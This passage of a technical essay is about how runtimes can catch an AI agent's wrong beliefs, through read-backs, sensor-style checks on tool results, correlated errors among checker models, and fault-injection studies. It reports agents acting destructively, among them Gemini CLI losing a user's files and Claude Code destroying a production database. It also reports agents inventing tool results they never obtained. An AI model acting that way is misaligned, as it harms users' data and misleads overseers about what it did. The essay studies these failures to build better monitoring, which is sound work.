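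On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 leased by XL Airways Germany left Perpignan on a check flight before its return to Air New Zealand. It had three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the aircraft without properly protecting the sensors, and water had entered two of them. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the water froze shortly after the aircraft reached about 32,000 feet and held the vanes of both sensors at angles typical of cruising flight. Albright's case study, which quotes the official accident report, gives the angles as 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. The crew got no warning of the blockage. The flight computers relied on the two stuck sensors and disregarded the third, which still worked.

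The crew then tested the system that should keep the aircraft from stalling. They slowed down at about 3,000 feet and waited for the computers to intervene, but the stuck sensors prevented this. The working sensor set off a stall warning at 99 knots, but the crew lost control while trying to recover, and the aircraft crashed into the sea about a minute later, killing all seven people on board. The stuck sensors were only part of the cause. Airbus's manual places this test at 14,000 feet, and during the recovery nobody corrected the horizontal stabiliser, which the automatic trim had moved fully nose-up.

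The aircraft had a check that still worked despite the ice. One computer calculated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. The results differed, and a message to check the weight appeared on a display, but the crew didn't notice it. This check was a form of analytical redundancy, since the fuel calculation didn't use an angle-of-attack sensor.

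The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, describes a similar failure. On 5 November 2014, angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 of three froze on an Airbus A321 climbing from Bilbao with 109 people on board. The computers compared each sensor with the mean of all three and rejected any that deviated too far. As long as sensors 1 and 2 passed, later calculations used only those two. As the aircraft sped up, the frozen angle exceeded the permitted limit, so the computers pushed the nose down, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute. During the descent, the computers rejected sensor 3, which was working correctly.

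The captain stopped the descent by pulling back on the sidestick and had to keep pulling. A fault message also named sensor 3, and technicians on the ground first suggested switching off its data unit, but doing so changed nothing. They then looked at the values from all three sensors and suspected that sensors 1 and 2 had frozen. When the crew switched off the unit for sensor 2, the protection system shut down and the aircraft handled normally again. This is a good reason for an agent's runtime to log the individual readings as well as the result of the vote.

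### How often language models make the same mistake

Developers often ask a second language model to check the first, or let several models vote. The models' errors can share a cause because the models learn from similar text with similar methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, the pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even after the analysis accounted for company.

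Correlation also limits what a larger panel can add. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine model judges. The effective number of independent votes among k judges with average correlation ρ is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For this panel, the formula gives 2.18 independent votes. An unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 1/ρ, or about 2.6 votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

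The average correlation between pairs of models can still make a panel look safer than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, measured how often every model fails on the same question, a rate that limits the accuracy of any method that selects one of their answers. On open-ended mathematics and coding questions, pairwise correlations understated this rate by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. On multiple-choice questions the rate was close to zero, perhaps because with so many models and so few options, at least one model usually picks the right answer by luck.

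A panel of models can include the right answer and still vote for a wrong one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Part of that gap is because the vote counts weak models as much as strong ones. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

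Voting can still reduce errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three versions of agent-written software cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It adds that varied models can't correct an error in the specification they all work from. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models chosen for their diversity gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks, though the gains were mostly modest. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the diverse groups gave 9.0 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 9.9. The largest reduction, 4.3 per 100, came on the very hard Humanity's Last Exam, where they also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered. When voting is used to check an agent, the runtime can treat an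 undecided vote as an alarm.

### A second model or a second tool as a check

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the effects of accuracy and correlation. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 4% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept 8.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 reduces this to 7.2%, while halving both error rates at a correlation of 0.3 reduces it to 3.7%.

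Experiments by Gorbett and colleagues show the same pattern. They tested 15 open-weight models, with reasoning switched off in those that offered it, and used probes to read each model's verdict from its activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A developer choosing a checker should therefore consider its accuracy on the task before considering who made it.

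Across all pairs, the second model exposed only about 40% of the better model's errors. The errors it misses make agreement between models less reliable as evidence. Suppose 10% of an agent's reports that it has saved a record are false, and a checker accepts every true report. If the checker also accepts 20% of the false reports, 2.2% of the reports it accepts are false. If it accepts 60% of them, and so exposes only 40%, the figure rises to 6.3%. Checking the database directly would lower it to 0.2% if that check missed only 2% of failed writes. These rates are illustrative, since the experiments tested claims from standard datasets, not agents' reports about their surroundings.

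Gorbett and colleagues also tested a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They gave the models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. Like a parity relation, the check exposes only errors that break the rule, here that exactly one claim is true. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the dataset.

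A second model that reads only the agent's log can catch a misreading of the log, such as a report of success after an empty query result. It cannot independently catch a log that is wrong but plausible, for instance because a tool silently returned a corrupted value. Both models then rely on the same bad data, as if they were reading the same faulty meter on a power grid. A monitor that shares its sources with the agent has the same weakness. If the second model queries the database itself, most of the added protection comes from the new observation, and a short script that runs the same query could provide it with less compute.

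The new observation must also reach the environment by a separate route. Suppose an agent updates a customer's address, then confirms it with a search tool and a reporting tool that both read from the same cache, a stored copy kept for speed. If the update reached the cache but not the database, both tools will show the new address. The second tool adds no evidence because it reads the same copy as the first. The runtime could instead query the main database directly, or compare the address with one that a different system produces from the database, such as the label on the next parcel. If the addresses differ, the runtime should hold back the next action, because a warning achieves little when nobody acts on it, as the A320's weight message shows.

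## The coding agent that moved files into a folder that did not exist

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, lost the files in a folder he had asked a coding agent to reorganise. The agent, Google's open-source Gemini CLI, runs commands on the user's own computer. By Gupta's account, the agent's command to create a new folder failed, but it then moved the files as if the folder existed. In observer terms, it predicted the result of its action and skipped the correction.

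### What the record shows

Gupta, who describes himself as a product manager and not a developer, had a test folder left over from experiments with Claude Code, a rival agent from Anthropic. He asked Gemini CLI to rename that folder and move its contents into a new one named "anuraag_xyz project". WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) reconstructs what followed. The agent noted that it could not rename the folder it was working in, so it proposed to create the new folder and move the files there. It ran the command to create the folder, then this one:

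`move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`

The asterisk stands for every file, and the two dots stand for the parent folder. Gupta later looked for the new folder on his desktop and couldn't find it. He asked the agent to undo its work, and it searched for the files without success.

This case rests on one user's record, the session log that Gupta published. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the event to 21 July 2025, calls the log a "purported record" and lists a single press report, WinBuzzer's, which draws on Gupta's post. Mashable's *Google Gemini deletes user’s code* (2025) adds only that a person who answered on a matching social media account confirmed writing the post. Google did not respond to Mashable's request for comment, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*.

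The agent's explanation of its error is weaker evidence than the log. In its last message, it wrote that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently" and that the files had moved to an unknown location. This was a guess, because a language model explains an earlier mistake by writing new text from the same log the user can read, and the agent had not checked whether the folder existed. It added that its restrictions kept it from searching outside the project folder. The best evidence that the command failed is that Gupta couldn't find the folder afterwards. Nobody has established why it failed. One commenter in a Hacker News discussion, reproduced on the site frontpage, suspected the sandbox, the restrictions meant to keep the agent inside the project folder.

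### How a move can destroy a file

The Windows command `move` puts a file inside the target if the target is an existing folder. Otherwise it treats the target as a new name for the file, according to tldr's *move*. If the parent folder contains no folder named "project", moving notes.txt to "..\project" produces a file named "project" there. Moving a second file to the same target then replaces the first. According to Microsoft's documentation, `move` asks before it overwrites a file, except when a batch script runs it. An agent's runtime may run its commands that way.

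Gupta concluded that Windows had done this to every file in turn, so that only the last one survived. This explanation also appears in the incident database and the press, but it is doubtful. Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had worked out the analysis with AI help. Commenters on frontpage disputed it and contradicted each other. One wrote that `move` refuses to move several files to a single name, and another wrote that it creates the missing folder. A third pointed out that overwriting should have left one file named after the missing folder, and that no such file appears in the log.

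An agent that moves files one at a time into a folder that does not exist will overwrite them if the moves don't require confirmation. It is still unclear whether this explains Gupta's loss. Either way, the agent did not check that the destination folder existed before moving the files.

### The missing check on five files

The missing check is a read-back, like the database query for the newly saved customer record in the earlier example. Suppose a folder holds five files. An agent tries to create a destination folder, doesn't notice that the command failed, and moves the files there one at a time with the overwrite prompt switched off. With a read-back, the runtime records what it expects before each command. The folder should exist after the first command, and each move should lower the source count by one and raise the destination count by one. After each command, the runtime lists the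 contents of both locations and compares them with what it expected.

The table counts an existing folder as 1 and a missing one as 0. A missing folder contains no files.

| Command | Predicted folder, source, destination | Found folder, source, destination | Mismatch | Files whose contents survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create folder | 1, 5, 0 | 0, 5, 0 | −1, 0, 0 | 5 |
| Move file 1 | 1, 4, 1 | 0, 4, 0 | −1, 0, −1 | 5 |
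| Move file 2 | 1, 3, 2 | 0, 3, 0 | −1, 0, −2 | 4 |
| Move file 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 2, 0 | −1, 0, −3 | 3 |
| Move file 4 | 1, 1, 4 | 0, 1, 0 | −1, 0, −4 | 2 |
| Move file 5 | 1, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | −1, 0, −5 | 1 |

File counts have no noise, so the threshold can be zero and any mismatch raises the alarm. In this case, the alarm comes at the first command, when all five files are still in place.

Weaker checks catch the error later or not at all. A runtime that compares only the counts detects the problem after the first move, in time to save every file, though one has the wrong name by then. A runtime that looks only at the source folder never raises an alarm, because the files leave it exactly as planned. A third check uses the rule that moving files should not change their total number (a parity relation). If the runtime also counts the stray file named after the missing folder, the total is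 still five after the first move and drops to four after the second, so the alarm comes only after one file has been lost.

The timing of the check matters more if a single command moves all the files, as Gupta's agent tried to do. A read-back after that command would be too late, because only one of the five files would be left. The runtime has to check that the folder exists before the command runs.

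A command can also check that the target folder exists. One commenter on Gupta's post showed that if the target ends in a backslash, `move` does not treat it as a new file name. If the folder doesn't exist, `move` reports that it cannot find the path and moves nothing. On Linux, the equivalent command will not move several files unless the target is an existing folder. These safeguards add at most one character to the command, but they depend on the agent choosing the safe form every time, whereas a runtime can enforce a check.

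An error message from the failed command might have helped too, although fault-injection experiments show that agents sometimes overlook explicit errors. A read-back doesn't rely on the command to report its own failure.

### Execution monitoring in robot planning

Robot researchers worked on this problem more than fifty years ago. *Shakey the Robot* describes a mobile robot with a limited ability to perceive and model its surroundings, which a group at the Stanford Research Institute developed from 1966 to 1972. In *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, Munson (1971) distinguished the external world from the robot's internal model of it, and argued that a robot that cannot fully model its environment must monitor whether its plan is succeeding.

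In Shakey's software, a program named STRIPS made the plans and another, PLANEX, supervised their execution. STRIPS describes each action by its preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before it, and its effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. For the five files, the descriptions could be:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create folder D | Nothing named D exists | D is a folder | Nothing named D exists |
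| Move file F from S to D | F is in S; D is a folder; D holds nothing named F | F is in D | F is in S; D holds nothing named F |

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) stored plans in a triangle table, which records the facts each action needs and which earlier action supplies them. For any point in the plan, PLANEX can use the table to find every fact that the remaining actions and the goal still depend on. It looks for the latest point at which all of those facts hold and continues from there. If it finds none, the robot needs a new plan.

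After the attempt to create the folder fails, the remaining moves need all five files to be in the source and D to be a folder. D is not a folder, so PLANEX would try to create it again. If someone had already created it and moved two of the files, PLANEX would start with the third. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes how PLANEX can repeat parts of a plan and execute only the part that the task still requires. A runtime that copied this method would need to limit the repetitions, because a sandbox that blocks a command once will probably block it again.

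PLANEX also catches errors that a read-back misses, because it checks every fact the rest of the plan needs, including those established by earlier actions. A read-back checks only the effects of the latest action. If a colleague deletes the destination folder after the agent has verified the third move, PLANEX will detect this before the fourth. The folder could still disappear between the check and the move, and only a check made at the instant of writing would catch that.

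### Which effects a runtime can check

*Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) describes a later planner that could also repair its plans. Wilkins assumed that new information arrives as predicates, which are statements such as "the box is in room 3". For a robot, this leaves out much of the difficulty, since somebody still has to turn camera images into such statements. For files and databases, the computer supplies them directly, since an operating system can report whether a folder exists and a database can count its rows. A programmer can write down the preconditions and effects of a common command once, and every agent that uses the command can rely on them.

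Many other actions are harder to monitor. Some have delayed effects. For example, when an agent cancels a subscription, the account may stay active until an overnight job processes the request. Checking immediately raises a false alarm, and waiting until morning gives the agent hours to act on an unconfirmed belief. Other effects stay hidden, such as whether a message accepted by a mail server reached the recipient's inbox. Gupta's case had some of this difficulty, because the destination lay outside the folder the agent could inspect. A cautious runtime would block an irreversible command if it couldn't observe the result.

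Other effects are hard to state. If a user asks the agent to make a function easier to read, the runtime can test whether the program still works, but not whether the function is easier to read. An agent can also write a new script whose effects nobody has listed. The agent could predict them itself, but if it misunderstood something when it wrote the script, its prediction might be wrong for the same reason. General rules, such as the rule that moving files does not change how many there are, avoid this problem because they don't depend on the agent's understanding of its code.

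### Checkpoints and confirmation in coding tools

Coding tools now offer checkpoints, which are saved copies of a project that the user can restore. They limit the damage from a wrong belief but do not detect it, and their coverage varies. Gemini CLI saves a copy before the agent changes files with tools such as its file editor, but users have to switch the feature on, according to Google's *Checkpointing*. Anthropic warns that checkpoints in Claude Code do not track files that shell commands modify, so they could not undo a series of moves like Gupta's. By default, the coding agent Cline saves a copy whenever it edits a file or runs a command, according to Cline's *Checkpoints*. A copy made before the first move would have preserved Gupta's files because the originals were inside the project.

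Tools can also ask the user to approve a command. Claude Code lets users specify which actions require their permission, but some programmers prefer to let the agent decide more for itself, partly to save time, as Fortune (2026) reports. Approval is also a weak check on the agent's beliefs. The command that Gupta's agent ran looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that the folder was missing. A better approval prompt would show the command with the results of testing its preconditions.

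Automatic read-back seems less established. In *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a user of the coding tool Cursor complained that the agent had not compared file counts before and after a bulk rename. Cursor's representative replied that developers are training models to validate such results. The representative also recommended a dry run, in which the agent prints every planned rename so someone can check that the new names are all different.

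### A production database deleted in 2026

A better-documented loss happened to Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course site DataTalks.Club. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases from a written description. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, which it relies on as its record of what exists. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev, traces the accident to a chain of individually reasonable decisions. The state file was missing from Grigorev's computer, and the agent was running in a mode that skips permission requests. In *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (2026), Grigorev wrote that he had let the agent produce and apply a Terraform plan without going through it himself.

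The agent then obtained the old state file, which also covered the live site, and ran Terraform's "destroy" command. This deleted two sites, a database with 2.5 years of records and the snapshots Grigorev had counted on as backups, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day.

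Unlike in Gupta's case, the destructive command worked as designed, so a read-back could only have confirmed the loss. Terraform can list everything it is about to delete, however. That list should contain only unwanted resources, so finding a live database on it would reveal the mismatch before any data is lost. Grigorev has since added delete protection and a periodic test that restores the database from a backup, which serves as a read-back for the belief that a usable backup exists.

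## Tools that return wrong values in fault-injection experiments

A read-back protects an agent only if the tool used for the check returns the right value. Many tools fail with a timeout or a message that a file does not exist. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) calls these loud failures, and calls failures without an error message quiet failures. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) cites a production system in which a tool returned a stored copy of a web error page, and the agent used it to write a confident but invented analysis. People reading the output were the first to catch 70% of that system's quiet failures.

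Researchers use fault injection to measure how well agents notice tool failures. A program placed between the agent and its tools replaces chosen replies with errors or false values. Because the researchers know when each fault occurred, they can count the faults the agent missed and the false alarms it raised.

### Four faults in 24 tasks

Kraishan took 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark in which agents operate simulated file systems, vehicles, travel bookings and trading accounts. A typical task needs about seven tool calls. Each trial contained at most one fault. To create a quiet failure, the program altered the reply after a call had succeeded, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60%, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field. The environment stayed correct, and later calls worked normally.

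The six models formed three pairs: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the "thinking" and "instruct" versions of Qwen3. One model in each pair is a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers or acts. All three families now include stronger models. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and analysed 1,694, excluding those where the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault.

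A language model then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It saw one tool call, the reply and what the agent wrote next, but wasn't told whether there had been a fault. Kraishan also coded a sample by hand and agreed with the judge on 85.9% of the 92 trials that both coded. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.69.

In the table, the last row covers only fault-free trials in which the call shown to the judge had succeeded.

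| Condition | What the agent received | Trials | Treated as a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | An error saying the call took too long | 379 | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | An error saying the tool is unavailable | 273 | 91.2% |
| Renamed parameter | An error rejecting an argument | 284 | 91.2% |
| Wrong value | A normal-looking reply with false content | 374 | 58.8% |
| No fault | The real reply | 306 | 26.8% |

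The agents noticed the three loud faults almost equally often (91.3% overall), although each calls for a different response. Timeouts and wrong values are the fairest to compare because both occurred at a median of step two. The agents seem to react more to the error message than to the content of the reply.

### Correcting for complaints about good results

On its own, 58.8% suggests that agents catch most wrong values. But the same agents also complained about 26.8% of results that were fine. An agent that complains this freely will complain about some wrong values by luck, without having recognised the error. Suppose these lucky complaints are as common for wrong values as for right ones, and call the share of wrong values that the agents really recognised d. Then:

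0.588 = d + (1 − d) × 0.268

This gives d = 0.44, so the agents recognised fewer than half of the wrong values. The same correction lowers the figure for loud failures only from 91% to 88%.

The fault-free rate also shows that complaints make a poor alarm. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tool results are wrong. At the measured rates, the agent would complain about 29 of the wrong results and about 255 of the 950 correct ones. Only about one complaint in ten would concern a wrong value, so an operator would soon stop reading them.

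### Reasoning models reported fewer problems

In 450 matched pairs of fault trials, reasoning models, which deliberate before acting, treated the tool's result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered about equally often, where recovery means leaving the environment in the same state as the same model's fault-free run.

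The differences are largest for Qwen3, at 16.6 points for noticing and 17.8 for changing the next action. The DeepSeek pair shows no reliable difference on either measure. DeepSeek-R1 also sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so those calls never ran. Three pairs are too few for a general claim about reasoning models.

The judge worked from what the agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counts as having missed it. Kraishan counts any next call that differs from the faulty one as a change of plan, but an agent that doesn't suspect a wrong value also usually makes a different call next. The extra changes of plan are therefore weak evidence that reasoning models handle faults better.

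### Fault-free runs that disagree

Running a task twice and comparing the results would be a poor way to detect faults, because the results often differ even when there is no fault. In Kraishan's data, two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The rate was 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended thinking, but 41.7% for three of the six models.

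After a tool returned a wrong value, 60.4% of runs ended in the same state as a fault-free run. An alarm triggered by any difference in end state would go off in 39.6% of runs with a wrong value and 36.7% of runs without a fault, so ordinary variation between runs hides the fault. Only a missing tool had a clearly larger effect, with 39.9% of runs ending in the same state as a fault-free run.

Comparing end states also misses wrong answers given to the user. The injected errors changed what the agent read but not what the environment stored. If an agent reads a false fuel level and reports it to the user, the stored fuel level is still correct, so the end states match.

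Making the model less random only partly removes the differences between identical runs. Kraishan sampled at a temperature of 1, which lets a model vary its wording and choices. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, used a temperature of 0, where a model should nearly always choose its most likely next word. On about 15% of tasks, one of two identical GPT-4o-mini runs was still marked correct and the other incorrect.

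*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave every agent the same recorded log up to the moment of the fault, then let it continue freely. Each of the 167 situations from online commerce had three versions, with the correct value, a plausible wrong value or an open error. Across ten recent models, a wrong value cut task success to roughly half of what it was with the correct value, while open errors did less harm. The difference between wrong values and open errors therefore does not depend on agents having reached the fault by different routes, and it persists in newer models than Kraishan's.

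### Experiments on recovery

Agents can learn to handle tool failures well when the failures produce an obvious error. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained small open models on more than 50,000 task records with examples of recovery from tool failures. When a tool fails, their system also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and applies its remedy. Gemma 3 12B's recovery rate rose from 23.75% to 89.68% with the full system, and was 61.4% without the lookup. The lookup starts only after the system detects an error, so it offers little protection against a wrong reply that looks normal.

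*ReliabilityBench* (Aayush Gupta, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 1,280 trials on scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping tasks. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and one that also wrote reflections on its failures recovered from 35 of 52. These counts include only explicit errors, although the agents also received incomplete data in some trials. Rewording the user's request lowered the success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%, so some failures that operators blame on tools may come from the wording of the request.

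*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared loud and quiet failures directly. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks, many with alternative tools that an agent can use if one fails. Zhu, Ma and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all of which now have stronger successors. Even when the instructions warned of tool failures, the agents' recovery rate was 37 points lower for quiet failures than for loud ones.

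Larger models may close this gap slowly. Among the six open models that Zhu and colleagues tested, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points in success on fault-free tasks but only 5 points in recovery. This trend is based on few models and does not measure the effect of better training, which greatly improved recovery in PALADIN.

### Why warnings help in some experiments

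In 480 of the 1,920 trials, all with the Claude pair, Kraishan added a line to the instructions telling the agent to briefly check after every tool call whether the result was what it expected. The line made no measurable difference. The agents treated 60.6% of quiet failures as problems without it and 59.6% with it.

An earlier experiment found that a short warning could greatly improve some models' accuracy. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), together with the output of a broken calculator whose answers had a changed digit, a wrong sign, or too many or too few digits. The warning told the model that the tool could be wrong and asked it to verify the output. Among models told to reason step by step, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and Command R+'s from 60% to 84%. GPT-4 gained only three points,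 from 86%.

Kraishan suggests that the difference comes from the task, because Sun and colleagues' models judged a single output on request, while Kraishan's agents had to notice an error in the middle of a longer plan. That is probably part of the explanation, but a second experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that it also matters whether a model can check the output independently. They showed two models an image from a simulated household robot and asked whether to accept the output of its object detector or its action planner. The models again judged one output at a time, but the warning changed their scores by two points or less in seven of eight comparisons, on a 100-point scale that penalises both misses and false rejections. A model can redo a short sum and compare the answers, but it has no such way to establish what is in a picture or how much fuel is in a car.

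Warnings can also cause false alarms. When Sun and colleagues asked models only to accept or reject the calculator's output, the smaller models mostly trusted it too much without a warning, but rejected many correct results when given warnings or other hints. For these models, a warning worked much like a lower threshold for rejecting an output.

Zhu and colleagues' warning in ToolMaze helped some models a lot. With quiet failures that affected only one call, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 6.75% of tasks without the warning and 43.25% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 5.75% to 27.75%, while MiniMax M2.7 did not improve. But Zhu and colleagues deliberately used obvious errors, such as negative prices or the weather for a different city, which common sense was enough to spot. Their warning was also more specific than Kraishan's. They told the agent to look for missing fields, unreasonable values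 and wrong types, mentioned that other combinations of tools might do the job, and said when to stop and report the failure.

Panthi and Abdelfattah tested which part of a warning matters. They wrote a program that checks each tool result and, if the result breaks a rule, attaches a note that names the rule and lists other tools the agent could try. On ToolMaze tasks with quiet failures, the notes raised the completion rate from 10.9% to 28.1% across four DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose instructions already mentioned possible faults. The gain disappeared when they removed the list of tools. When they kept the list but replaced the name of the broken rule with a general caution, the agents did about as well as with the full note.

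Kraishan's extra line gave the agents neither a way to check a value nor an alternative tool. The lack of an alternative tool can't explain why detection stayed the same, since Panthi and Abdelfattah measured completed tasks, but it would limit what an agent could do after noticing a wrong value. An agent that notices may still fail to finish the repair. Zhang and colleagues added a simple checker that made agents notice wrong values and request them again more often, but the agents completed only slightly more tasks. A better sensor check also cannot help agents that keep a wrong belief even after receiving the correct evidence, as some do.

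### A monitor that reads only the log

An ordinary program could check the log for wrong values that agents overlook. Gurram tested one that uses no language model and takes about 7 microseconds per run. It withholds the agent's answer after a second tool or formatting error, or if the answer contains a number that appears in no tool result. The number rule targets invented results, which Gurram found to be common. In up to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, agents reported the result of a tool they had never run.

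Gurram tested the effect of a silent fault by changing one argument in the agent's first tool call to a wrong but valid one, for example from London to Manchester. The tool then returned the correct result for the wrong argument. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, this raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%.

The monitor's error rule fired on 3.2% of 374 runs with such a change and on 3.5% of the same tasks without it. The rule can't detect the change because a call with a valid argument runs normally and produces no error. The number rule also misses the change because Manchester's temperature does appear in a tool result. To catch it, a program would have to compare the city in the executed call with the city in the user's request.

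The monitor did no better than random selection at finding wrong answers in general. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, it withheld 186 answers to tasks that Gurram could score. Without the monitor, the same model got 100 of those tasks wrong, whereas 186 tasks chosen at random would have included about 130 wrong answers. Differences between runs account for some of this shortfall. Any monitor that withholds answers will reduce the number of wrong ones users see, so developers should compare it with one that withholds the same number at random.

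### Testing the value itself

Before using a sensor's reading, engineers in industrial plants often check that it has the right type, lies within a possible range, has not changed faster than the equipment allows and agrees with related readings. Panthi and Abdelfattah's program applies similar tests to tool results and learns the rules from fault-free runs. It learns, for example, which fields always appear, which numbers are always positive, which categories a field can take, which of two dates comes first and which pairs of numbers are linearly related. It derived 15,041 such rules from 400 tasks in under two seconds.

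On difficult ToolMaze tasks, the program flagged 79.6% of quiet faults and wrongly flagged 1.39% of correct results. If false alarms are independent, a task with 11 tool calls has about a 14% chance of at least one. Detection fell to 46% on faults modelled on published production incidents, which the rules did not anticipate.

A number that is off by 20 to 60% is harder to catch than a negative price. For example, if a car's 50-litre tank holds 30 litres and the tool reports 42, the reading is 40% too high but still below the tank's capacity.

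| Test | Result for 42 litres | What the runtime needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Passes | The expected format |
| Range | Passes | The size of the tank |
| Rate of change | Alarm | An earlier reading, the car's highest fuel consumption and whether anyone has refuelled |
| Relation between fields | Alarm, if the related fields are correct | A formula that connects them |
| Second reading | Alarm, if the fault affects only one call | That repeating the call is harmless and the level has not changed |

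A type test can't detect the error, because the altered value is still a number. A range test detects it only when the reading exceeds the 50-litre maximum. If the true level is equally likely to be anywhere between empty and full, this happens in 17% of cases when the reading is 20% too high, and in 38% when it is 60% too high. A reading that is too low never falls outside the range.

The runtime could instead learn a narrower range from past readings and raise an alarm at three standard deviations from the average. A fault that shifts an average reading by 20% then triggers the alarm only if the standard deviation is below 6.7% of the average. For a 60% shift, the standard deviation must be below 20% of the average. A patient's body temperature is steady enough for this, but the level of a tank that someone regularly empties and refills is not.

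A test of the rate of change is much stricter. If the tool reported 31 litres ten kilometres ago, the level can't have risen to 42 without a stop for fuel. But the test needs an earlier reading, and in Kraishan's trials the wrong value typically came at the second step, when the agent often wouldn't have had one. The runtime also has to allow for legitimate jumps. Otherwise it will reject a correct reading after the driver fills the tank, just as HAKUTO-R's software rejected a correct altitude reading when the ground beneath the lander dropped away.

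Checking the relations between fields can catch a wrong value on the first reading. Suppose the tool also reports that the car can travel 300 km and gets 10 km per litre. A level of 42 litres would mean a range of 420 km, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong. Panthi and Abdelfattah's program looks only for straight-line relations between two fields, so if the consumption varied, a programmer would have to supply this rule. If the tool calculated the range from the false fuel level, the numbers would agree and the check would miss the error, as with false meter readings on a power grid that satisfy every relation.

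Reading the value twice would have exposed most of Kraishan's wrong numbers, since each fault affected only one call. This check adds a call each time, and the runtime must limit it to read-only tools, because repeating a purchase would buy the item twice. A persistent fault, such as a wrong cache entry, returns the same false value both times. If the agent also has no earlier reading or formula to check the value against, as with the price of an unfamiliar share, the runtime needs an independent source.

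## Acting on information that has gone out of date

An agent can read a correct value and still act on outdated information, because the value may change before it acts. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that publishes data snapshots. The agent reads that a snapshot has passed validation. While it prepares the command, another process changes the result to "failed", which revokes the approval, and the agent publishes the snapshot anyway. The log shows a correct reading followed by a sensible action. A read-back wouldn't reveal the error, since it would only confirm that the snapshot is public.

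### How long the gap lasts

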